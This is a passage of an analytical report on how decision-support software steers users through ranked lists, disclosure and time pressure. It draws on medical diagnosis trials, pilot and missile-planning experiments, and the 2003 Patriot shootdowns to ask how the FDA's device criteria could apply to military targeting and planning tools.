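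A list can shift a decision in three ways, even if the software states nothing false. People may favor whatever comes first, and they may stop looking for anything the list leaves out. The mix of options can also change how attractive each one seems, so adding a third drug can alter the choice between the other two.

### When the first suggestion becomes the default

A doctor who takes the top drug from a well-made ranking is using good information. The order is a problem only if people choose the top item more often than its merits justify. A researcher could measure this by showing people the same options in shuffled order. An older experiment with pilots shows what can happen when a computer makes a suggestion before the user has thought about the problem, though it did not test shuffled orders.

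Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four cases in which bad weather lay on their planned route. Ten pilots had to sketch any new route themselves, while the computer worked out fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they set on turbulence and rain. The computer suggested a route to the last ten as soon as each case began.

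In one case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose the computer's route around the north of a storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own route chose it, and six stayed farther from the storm. Both routes were reasonable. Pilots who sketched chose one leg at a time on a magnified map, where they could see how close the next leg ran to the storm and wonder whether the forecast was right. Most pilots who were shown a finished route looked at the national map and decided the route was fine.

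In another case, the program made a bad suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, compared with three of the ten who could request suggestions and one of the ten who sketched. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, an account of the same research, reports that four times as many pilots accepted the poor plan. That ratio is correct, but a difference of three pilots could easily arise by chance in groups this small.

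Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's bad route automatically also explored a substantially different route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several worked out a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterward that he preferred the western route. These pilots had compared alternatives, as a list is supposed to make people do, but they still accepted the computer's suggestion by default.

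The pilots had to create the alternatives themselves, so the experiment does not show how people treat the top item on a ranked list. Suggestions also did not always do harm. In a third case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the other 20 pilots took the better northern route.

### What the list leaves out

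A list of ten diagnoses looks thorough, and a doctor may assume that the right one is on it. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when it is not. At a Japanese university hospital, 22 physicians read 16 case histories and had two minutes to write down up to three diagnoses for each. Half of the physicians also saw an AI system's ten most likely diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in only eight of the 16.

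That error rate is plausible in practice. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, a study of real patients, also found the correct diagnosis in only half of the ten-item lists that an AI system produced.

| Cases | Physicians who included the correct diagnosis, with the AI's list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| List contained the correct diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
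| List lacked the correct diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Doctors seemed to do better with a complete list and worse with an incomplete one, and the two effects nearly canceled out. But none of the differences was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that an incomplete list makes doctors perform worse.

Harada and colleagues also counted two kinds of error among physicians who had the list. When the list contained the correct diagnosis, physicians failed to write it down 15.9% of the time. The researchers call this an omission error, though the FDA uses the term differently. The list probably did not cause these misses, since physicians without it missed the same diagnoses 27.3% of the time. In 14.8% of all cases, physicians made a commission error, meaning that every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the list.

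A second analysis of the trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), measures the list's influence more directly. Of the diagnoses written by physicians who saw the list, 70.2% were on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who did not see it. The gap was about 10 percentage points for the diagnosis a physician thought most likely and nearly 19 for the third. One plausible explanation is that doctors kept their own leading diagnosis and filled the remaining spaces from the list, where they might otherwise have written a disease the AI had missed.

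When the AI's list lacked the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses that physicians wrote matched an item on it. Doctors who never saw the list named the same wrong diseases about 41% of the time, so the list accounts for roughly 15 percentage points. The analysis treats a match with the AI's first item the same as a match with its tenth, so it cannot show whether order mattered.

Most interns said they checked the list right after reading the case, while most of the more senior doctors said they came up with their own diagnoses first. Interns made commission errors in 25% of cases and fully trained physicians in 9.4%. The senior doctors may have made fewer errors because they formed their own diagnoses first, or because they knew more medicine.

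Military analysts can miss a possible enemy plan in the same way, because the software's list omits it. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes software that lists what an enemy might do. An analyst enters the terrain, the enemy's units and some assumptions about how the enemy behaves, and the program generates every arrangement of units that fits. The researchers tested it on 18 members of the US armed forces, who listed possible enemy plans with and without its help. In one of the three scenarios, the program's list of four plans included none in which the enemy defended every approach.

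Some participants repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another, and reports that three were experts. Only one person left out the same plans when working by hand. The average quality of the participants' lists in that scenario still did not fall, and the software improved quality across all three scenarios.

A missing enemy plan can also affect later decisions. Weasel's designers meant its output to feed another program, Fox, which develops friendly plans and tests them in simulated battles against the enemy plans an analyst selects. If nobody notices that a full defense is missing, Fox will never test a friendly plan against one. The commander could then receive three different plans that share an untested weakness.

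### How an extra option changes the others

In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir published an experiment about a patient with hip osteoarthritis whose doctor planned to refer him to a surgeon. Physicians could make the referral alone or also start a new drug. When one drug was available, 47% prescribed it, but when two were available, only 28% prescribed either. This was surprising because adding an option should not make an existing one, in this case referral alone, more popular. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs had led doctors to stay with the existing plan.

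Roswarski and Murray failed to reproduce this result in 2006, and Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. Their trial presented an updated version of the hip case to 402 American physicians. When one drug was available, 57.5% prescribed it in addition to the referral, and when two were available, 67.8% prescribed one of them.

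The effect was larger in a second case, which resembled a real software alert. A patient with chronic back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and the alert suggested a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) instead. When the alert named one NSAID, 30.5% of physicians switched, compared with 56.4% when it named two or more. A third or fourth NSAID made no further difference. The share who switched was 55.2% with two, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. Physicians who picked at random would have switched 67%, 75% and 80% of the time, so random picking does not explain the result.

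The researchers chose NSAIDs with similar benefits and risks, so a doctor deciding between an opioid and an NSAID should learn little from seeing a second NSAID. Yet the additional names led about a quarter of the doctors to choose differently. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors may take the number of options in a category as an implicit recommendation. They see this as a way to improve care, and in this case it probably would be, since it steered doctors away from opioids. But a company could try the same technique to promote its own expensive drug, by listing three versions of it alongside one cheap competitor.

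The size of the effect is uncertain. The cases were online and involved no real patients, and the researchers excluded 49 participants after assigning them to groups. Women made up 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more, a wider gap than random assignment usually produces.

The layout of a list can affect the choice even if the options stay the same. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and others that grouped aggressive treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line. This made doctors 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment. The FDA counts order sets, which are menus of prepared orders for a given condition, among the outputs that can meet Criterion 3. Two order sets containing the same treatments would look identical to a regulator who counted options, though one might lead to noticeably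 more aggressive prescribing.

### Three plans and one real choice

A minimum-number rule for commanders would be easy to satisfy without offering a choice. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river within 36 hours, and its commander considers the objective worth up to 70 casualties. The software presents these three plans, with invented estimates:

| Plan | Hours to cross | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
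| A: Seize the north bridge at night | 10 | 20 |
| B: Attack the central bridge by day | 14 | 60 |
| C: March to the southern ford | 30 | 35 |

Plan A is faster than the others and would result in fewer deaths, so no commander who believes the estimates would choose B or C. The list satisfies a rule that requires three options, and it could also pass the doctrinal tests that military planners apply. Each plan falls within the limits on time and casualties, and the plans are distinguishable because they use different crossings at different times. But plans can be distinguishable even when only one is worth choosing.

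A stricter rule could exclude any plan that is no better than another on any criterion and worse on at least one. It would exclude plans B and C. If the software replaced C with a plan to build a new crossing upstream, which would take 30 hours and cause eight casualties, the commander would have to decide whether saving 20 hours is worth 12 more casualties. The commander should make that decision because it concerns the mission and soldiers' lives.

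However, this stricter rule depends on the criteria. With ten criteria, almost any bad plan will be best on at least one. The rule also depends on the estimates, which a reviewer cannot check by counting plans on a screen.

Leaving plan B on the list could do harm even if the list also includes the upstream crossing. Plan A beats B on time and casualties, whereas the upstream plan would cause fewer casualties than B but take longer. Psychologists have found that adding an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not clearly worse than the other, tends to make the first alternative more popular. They call this the attraction effect. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* cites demonstrations of it in choices of consumer products, lotteries, political candidates and policies. If commanders respond in the same way, including B would make them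 more likely to choose A, even though nobody would choose B.

This can happen even when software isn't designed to deceive. If a developer must always show three plans, sometimes only one of them will be good. The FDA's critics objected to this kind of artificial choice.

### What a list still offers

A defender of lists can answer that a single recommendation has the same faults in a more extreme form, since it is always first, leaves out every alternative, and gives the user nothing to compare it with. A commander who sees plan A beside two poor plans at least knows that the software evaluated other crossings, and may ask why it left out the option of building one. A commander who knows that the southern ford is only two hours away, for example, may also spot a mistake in the estimates for the poor plans.

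Some of the evidence supports this answer. The extra NSAIDs moved doctors toward a treatment that is usually safer, and the diagnosis list may have helped physicians when it contained the right answer. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky plan. Average performance did not fall with Weasel's incomplete list, but it had fallen in the flight-planning research when the computer proposed a bad route. They were comparing different people doing different tasks, so this is only a reasonable guess.

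The evidence that lists steer users is therefore a poor reason to replace them with single answers. But it counts against a narrower assumption in the FDA's 2022 rule, that software offering several options leaves the user's judgment intact.

### What a list rule would have to add

A rule that relied on lists would have to cover how the software made them. It could require the developer to disclose how the software generated the options, what it ruled out, what the ranking measures, and how far apart the top options are rated. A cardiologist would view the first drug on a list differently if the software rated it barely better than the second. The rule could also require software to show fewer options when the rest are clearly worse.

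These requirements are sensible, but the experiments do not show that disclosure would work. Harada and colleagues propose showing doctors the evidence behind each AI diagnosis, so that they can reject any based only on vague symptoms, but did not test the idea. In the Weasel study, every participant received a page listing the fixed rules the program used, and some still repeated its omission. Because nobody worked without the page, the study cannot show whether the page prevented other mistakes. Hayes and colleagues leave that question to future research.

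Another possible requirement is that users form their own view before they see the list. Hayes and colleagues report that in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997), which continued the flight-planning research, bad suggestions did less damage when people had first explored the problem themselves. The Weasel study did not find this. Four of the five people it describes as copying the program's omission had already made their own lists. Working alone first clearly did not protect everyone, but the four-out-of-five figure does not suggest that it made things worse, because two of the three procedures had people work that way.

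Before release, a developer could test fairly cheaply whether disclosure helps users notice missing options. The developer would remove a good option from some lists, explain to half of the test users how the software had selected the options, and count how many in each half noticed the omission. Shuffling the order for some users would show how much of the top item's popularity came from its position. An army could run the same test during a staff exercise, with experienced officers deciding beforehand which plans a good list should contain.

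## Whether users can check the basis in the time they have

Criterion 4 already covers some of the disclosure that a list rule would need, and it applies however many options the software shows. A doctor cannot judge the advice independently without seeing the supporting material, and may not be able to even with it if they must act within a minute.

### What the FDA wants doctors to see

The atrial fibrillation tool showed the basic disclosures, such as the software's purpose, its inputs and any missing patient data. The FDA also recommends that developers explain how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. It recommends that they describe the method's general approach, such as an expert panel or machine learning, the data it is based on and the results of clinical studies that tested it.

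The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the patients studied resemble their own, for example in sex, ethnicity and type of disease. It should also help them see whether the developer tested the algorithm on cases that were not used to build it. The FDA wants adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the doctor can check. One tool ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other is the depression tool that is still a device even though it offers a prioritized list. Both base their rankings on outcomes in a database of clinical studies, both show which patient information they use, and neither supports an urgent decision.

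The cancer tool also shows how the developer selected the studies and why the drugs appear in that order. It identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, marks the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drug labels. The depression tool is a device because it does not identify the reports, mark the best-matching studies or show the warnings, so the number of options cannot explain why the two tools are classified differently.

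A large amount of training data does not make up for missing explanations. In another of the FDA's examples, software lists follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA classifies the software as a device because the doctor cannot tell exactly which information it used, how independent the test cases were from the training cases, or which variables most influenced the advice. A doctor whose patient has unusually dense breasts would want to know how many such patients were among the 100,000.

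Useful disclosure can also be brief. The FDA accepts a tool that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and how many steps they walk each day. It compares the patient with similar people and shows limitations such as days with no step count. Before concluding that the disease has worsened, a doctor who sees that four days are missing can ask whether the patient left the step counter at home.

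Software that names one drug can meet Criterion 4 in the same way, and must do so to benefit from the 2026 enforcement policy.

### Whether doctors would use the material

The FDA based these recommendations on its experience evaluating decision support software. It does not cite an experiment showing that doctors who receive the material reject more wrong advice.

Suppose the cancer tool ranks five drugs and relies on three studies for each. At 20 minutes per report, an oncologist would need five hours to read all 15, far more time than an appointment allows. Reading a 30-second summary of each would take seven and a half minutes. If the software highlighted the two studies most relevant to the patient, the oncologist could read those summaries in a minute and open a full report only if something looked wrong. This kind of review is more realistic when developers follow the FDA's advice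 to put the most important information for the decision first and avoid information overload.

Even short material helps only if the doctor opens it, it contains a sign of the error, and the doctor notices the sign. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors open the material in 40% of cases where the advice is wrong, it contains a sign of the error in half of those, and doctors notice the sign 60% of the time. They would catch 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 12% of the errors by reading it. If better disclosure put a sign of every error in the material, they would still catch only 24%, because they would leave it unopened in most cases.

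A missing kidney test is easy to flag, and a doctor can recognize that a study of men in their fifties may not apply to a woman of 85. But an accurate summary of the intended method would not reveal a mistake in the developer's programming.

Disclosure could increase over-reliance. A doctor may find a recommendation more convincing because it comes with 15 references, even without opening any of them. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors wrong advice with and without the supporting material. They would also have to include correct advice, because material that makes doctors reject good and bad recommendations equally often does not help them tell the two apart.

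### What time pressure does

Software for time-critical decisions fails Criterion 4 no matter how well the developer documents it. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still does not make clear when a decision counts as time-critical.

The exclusion covers some fairly simple tools. In one FDA example, software applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's score of a suspected stroke patient's brain scan and indicates whether to start a specific drug. A stroke specialist may already know the scoring system and need only a few seconds to check the result. The tool still fails Criterion 4 because the decision is urgent.

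The FDA also claims that urgency increases automation bias, citing Cummings's 2004 paper. Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues tested a related idea in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Earlier research they review found that people under time pressure work faster, concentrate on the information they consider most important and ignore some of the rest. If doctors do the same, they may well skip the supporting material first.

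Participants in the experiment planned strikes by matching Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. There were not enough missiles to cover every mission, so a good plan also gave priority to the most important missions. Participants could match missiles by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best possible, and the researchers told participants this.

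The researchers analyzed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each had one ordinary five-minute session and one in which new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

The new orders doubled the odds of making more calls to the computer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For someone with an even chance of asking for help in the ordinary session, doubling the odds would raise that chance to 67% (interval 54% to 77%). Plan quality did not differ significantly between sessions. The researchers also found no significant change in three common sequences of actions, such as browsing, evaluating and then selecting an option, which together covered about 85% of what participants did.

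This is weak evidence for the FDA's claim, because people can use a computer more often without over-relying on it. The best plan in the urgent session came from a participant who accepted the computer's solution as good enough and then improved it by changing a pair of missiles. Several others relied on the computer too little, saying afterward that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think straight.

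In the urgent session, participants also had to make a second plan, which gave them a reason besides the deadline to ask for help. The computer never broke the warhead or navigation requirements, so the experiment could not show whether hurried people miss such errors more often.

US Navy research found clearer harm from time pressure, though not specifically from over-reliance on a computer. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes earlier tests in which experienced officers worked through simulated missions with the Navy's existing displays. Time pressure and ambiguous information made the officers' decisions more biased. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout a scenario despite new information. Those assessments were their own, but a hurried officer might keep to a computer's first answer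 in the same way.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more cautious than the FDA. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, they write that factors such as time constraints, workload and stress can either worsen or reduce automation bias. The students who were too rushed to use the computer show one way pressure could reduce it. The FDA's argument that urgency limits review is better supported than its general claim that urgency makes people trust software more.

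### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

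The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defense.

The display had shown the crew a single answer, which was wrong and based on weak evidence. Patriot identified missiles partly by how they flew, using broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, and that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

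The missing IFF reply could have had an innocent explanation. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure with no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted signals but did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely.

The crew also had little chance to ask anyone else. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach battalion headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that would have made them more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

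The crew's training encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered general threats but did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. Requiring the crew to follow procedure would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

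Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Breaking Defense says the Patriot batteries were operating in automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation, says the same, but only as a belief. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified target. If that was true of the Tornado, Patriot was working much like a decision aid, since it supplied one answer and people acted on it.

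After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*), apparently to give people more time to check before the system engaged anything. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

That safeguard failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

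The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. To avoid the mistake, the director needed to know what the order would make the system do, and evidence about the target would not have shown that. This is information about the software's current state rather than the basis of its advice, so a military version of Criterion 4 would have to cover both.

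An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. An Army general described the crews' job to Hawley's organization as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he blames the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing its crews poorly.

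The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it now teaches trainees to query Patriot to check its identification of a target. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The same automation in the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against missiles and aircraft. Kahn and colleagues compare it with the Army's Patriot because the two have similar levels of automation. Both can help people identify a target, recommend engaging it, or fire unless someone intervenes. The Navy and the Army chose to use them differently.

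Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, while the Navy favored human decisions. On Aegis, several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual includes a warning that would have been useful to the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. It warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to have as many aircraft as possible investigate a contact that does not reply.

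Under the manual, however, crews who are short of time should assume that a contact is an enemy if the correct reply does not come. A crew that followed this rule might well have fired at the Tornado too. The Navy gave its sailors better reasons to doubt the equipment, but did not tell them to act on those doubts when they had no time to investigate.

The most serious counterexample to the Navy's approach is the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Under the stress of fighting Iranian vessels, and with intelligence suggesting that an attack was likely that weekend, the crew misread or disregarded the software's correct output.

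The comparison rests on a few accidents, and the systems have different missions and operating conditions. The 1991 manual also came after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may not reflect how that crew had trained. The comparison still matters for a rule based on the form of the output. A reviewer who looked only at what Patriot and Aegis can do would find them very similar and miss the differences in staffing, training and default settings that affect whether anyone questions a wrong identification.

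### Showing the evidence against an assessment

The Navy began its TADMUS program in response to the Vincennes shootdown, to study how stress affects decisions and how to reduce the harm. The researchers found that officers mostly assessed a situation by matching it to ones they had seen before, much like Klein's fire commanders. They attributed 87% of the information exchanges involved in assessing a situation to this matching, and another 12% to officers constructing a story to explain what they were seeing.

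The officers also forgot or confused basic facts. Some mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and some remembered a descending aircraft as climbing or the reverse, an error like the one on the Vincennes. The researchers designed a display to reduce how much officers had to remember. An arrow showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and selecting an aircraft replayed its past movements.

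One panel, called the basis for assessment, went further than the FDA's recommendations for Criterion 4. It listed the evidence for and against the software's assessment that an aircraft was a threat, along with what was unknown and what an officer had to assume to accept that assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming it carried a weapon. An officer who saw that assumption could send a friendly aircraft to look.

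For the Tornado, such a panel might have listed the flight path and the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. It could have listed the unavailable codes as an unknown and a working transponder as an assumption. The crew could have read those few lines in the minute they had. Similarly, a medical tool that recommended a blood thinner could show the patient's recent fall and missing platelet count beside the reasons in favor.

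Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the display added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many targets, some highly ambiguous, and little time to deal with them.

Teams using the new display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. Observers checked once a minute and found the senior officers attending to the display 66% of the time on average. Experienced people can therefore use additional information under time pressure if designers organize it well, which is a reason to doubt that urgency always rules out a useful review.

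However, the researchers could not test the panels separately, so the improvement may have come from the movement history or some other feature rather than the list of evidence. None of these measures counts how often a team rejected a wrong assessment by the software. The program began because of a failure to spare harmless aircraft, and the teams might have become faster at recognizing real threats without becoming better at avoiding that mistake.

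### Checks that fit into a minute

A doctor can review part of the basis for a recommendation in advance, because the software's purpose, method and test results stay largely the same from one patient to the next. Only the facts about the individual patient are new at the moment of decision. A doctor who already knew a sepsis tool's weaknesses might need just a few seconds to see that it was using a temperature from six hours ago.

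The FDA could ask developers of urgent software to show in usability tests that trained professionals can find planted errors in the time they would normally have, instead of treating all such software as impossible to review. It already suggests usability testing for some products, though not as a way for time-critical software to qualify.

Patriot also shows the risk of relying on preparation. The Army had years to teach its crews when the system might be wrong, but it shortened their training and reduced their experience. Hawley adds that operators leave their posts before they become truly proficient, and that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations where their judgment matters most. A hospital whose junior doctors change departments every few months would face a similar problem.

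Device regulation can partly make up for users' lack of time because it lets people outside the emergency examine the software. The Patriot crew could not have discovered in one minute that the criteria for identifying missiles were too broad for that war. A reviewer with several months, a list of Iraq's missiles and the flight procedures for returning aircraft would have had a much better chance.

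## Sorting military tools by the FDA's test and who would enforce the result

An army would have to decide which military decision aids to send to an outside reviewer. It could sort them using the FDA's test, with fairly small changes of wording. Enforcing the result would be harder, because no outside agency can block the use of a faulty planning or targeting program the way the FDA can block a faulty medical device.

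### Criteria 3 and 4 in military wording

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA's January 2026 changes as incremental, and the two criteria that matter most here carry over in their revised form:

- Military Criterion 3: the software supports or provides recommendations to a commander, or to staff or crew trained for the decision. It fails if it gives one specific plan, target, finding or order.
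- Military Criterion 4: the software is intended to let that person review the basis of the recommendation independently, in the time the decision allows, without relying primarily on it. The basis includes the sources and their age, the assumptions, the test results and the mode the system is in.

Software that failed either criterion would need stricter review before use. Criterion 4 includes the system's mode because of the second Patriot shootdown.

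This version leaves out Criterion 1, under which medical software that analyzes an image or a signal is a device. A military equivalent would cover almost all software that uses radar or drone video, and a target list built from such data would fail no matter how many entries it had. That might be a sensible rule, but it would concern the software's inputs rather than the form of its advice.

### Four tools under the test

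| Tool | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Effect of the 2026 exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assistant that offers a division staff three courses of action | Passes | Passes if it shows its sources and assumptions | None needed |
| Ranked target list | Passes as a prioritized list | Can pass for strikes planned days ahead; fails if the user has only minutes | None |
| Air defense prompt to engage one aircraft | Fails | Fails | None, because it also fails Criterion 4 |
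| Casualty triage score | Fails | Fails in an emergency; can pass when staff plan evacuations well ahead | Could spare the slower version stricter review |

The planning assistant resembles the research program Fox. A staff with two days to plan has time to question the assistant's assumptions. If the assistant displayed only its best plan, it would fail Criterion 3, and the exception would apply only if the developer could show that no other plan was workable.

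The ranked target list passes Criterion 3 too easily. A list of five drugs gives a doctor alternatives for one patient, and the doctor will usually choose one. The entries on a target list are often not alternatives, since a force may strike all of them. Each entry also contains a finding, such as that a certain building is an enemy command post. A user with a list of 40 targets gets only one opinion about each, so the list is closer to 40 single diagnoses than to a choice among 40 treatments.

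A triage program could pass in the same way if it scored ten casualties and ranked them by risk. The medic would see a list, but only one assessment of each casualty. A military rule would therefore have to depend on the number of alternatives offered for each decision, rather than the number of items on the screen.

The length of a target list also affects Criterion 4. An officer who has to review 40 targets in an eight-hour shift can spend 12 minutes on each, but only 72 seconds if there are 400, even if the strikes are days away. A reviewer of the software would need to know how many recommendations each person handles, which a demonstration might not reveal.

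Public descriptions of current US targeting software give too little detail to classify it. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described them as a network of AI agents that keeps human judgment at the center of targeting decisions. He did not say whether an officer using the tools sees one proposed target or several, or how long the officer has to check them.

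The same report describes a revision of US military targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure. The revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such software would no longer be a decision aid, and neither criterion would fit it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

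The air defense prompt is the easiest of the four to classify. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot showed its crew a single recommendation, and they had about a minute to act. Adding "hold fire" and "query again" to the screen would turn the prompt into an option list, but the prompt would still fail Criterion 4 because of the time limit.

The triage score's status under the FDA's test depends on how soon someone must act on it. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* counts software that predicts long-term cardiovascular risk as exempt, while Deoras placed such a tool under enforcement discretion. Both agree that the FDA regulates software that predicts an imminent event for an urgent decision, and a score for a soldier who may be bleeding to death fits that description.

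Whether a tool passes also depends on who uses it. A score shown to an infantry soldier with first-aid training would fail the medical Criterion 3 even if it came with several options, because the soldier is not a health care professional.

### Army software that device law already reaches

Unlike the other three tools, the triage score is medical. The US Army's APPRAISE-HRI estimates a casualty's risk of heavy bleeding. The legal definition of a device has no exception for patients on a battlefield. The FDA may already have cleared the software, but its classification does not depend on clearance. Such a tool would probably fail Criterion 4 in an emergency, and would also fail Criterion 1 if it analyzed a monitor's waveform.

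Research on similar software shows why an outside check is useful. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* cites a review by Oakley and colleagues of 25 machine-learning models that predict hemorrhage or the need for a transfusion. Models based on several common methods scored above 0.9 for area under the curve, meaning they would rank a randomly chosen patient with the problem above one without it more than 90% of the time. But in most of the studies, researchers had not tested the models on patients from elsewhere.

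Software can also score high on that measure and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 casualties are bleeding heavily, and the software flags 90% of them and 15% of the others. It will flag 18 who are bleeding heavily and 27 who are not, so only 40% of its warnings will be right. A medic with two units of blood would want to know that figure, and a reviewer can ask for it regardless of whether the software displays a score, a list or an order.

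The Army's medical software may therefore have to satisfy a civilian agency that did not order it. No such agency would examine a program that the same headquarters used to rank enemy positions for attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version covers how the department designs, buys, tests and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that a person has selected.

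The directive therefore covers an air defense prompt built into a missile system, but not a planning assistant on a headquarters computer. It covers the target list if the list is part of a weapon system. If separate software suggests the target and an officer passes the coordinates to an artillery crew, the directive appears to cover only the weapon the crew fires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

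*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close this gap by counting software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the existing framework and tighten its definitions. Under CSIS's broader definition, the directive would cover some targeting software, but probably not software that only compares plans for moving a division.

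Senior defense officials must also approve some weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and they can stop a program. However, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of it in cases of urgent military need, whereas the FDA treats urgency as a reason for more oversight of medical software.

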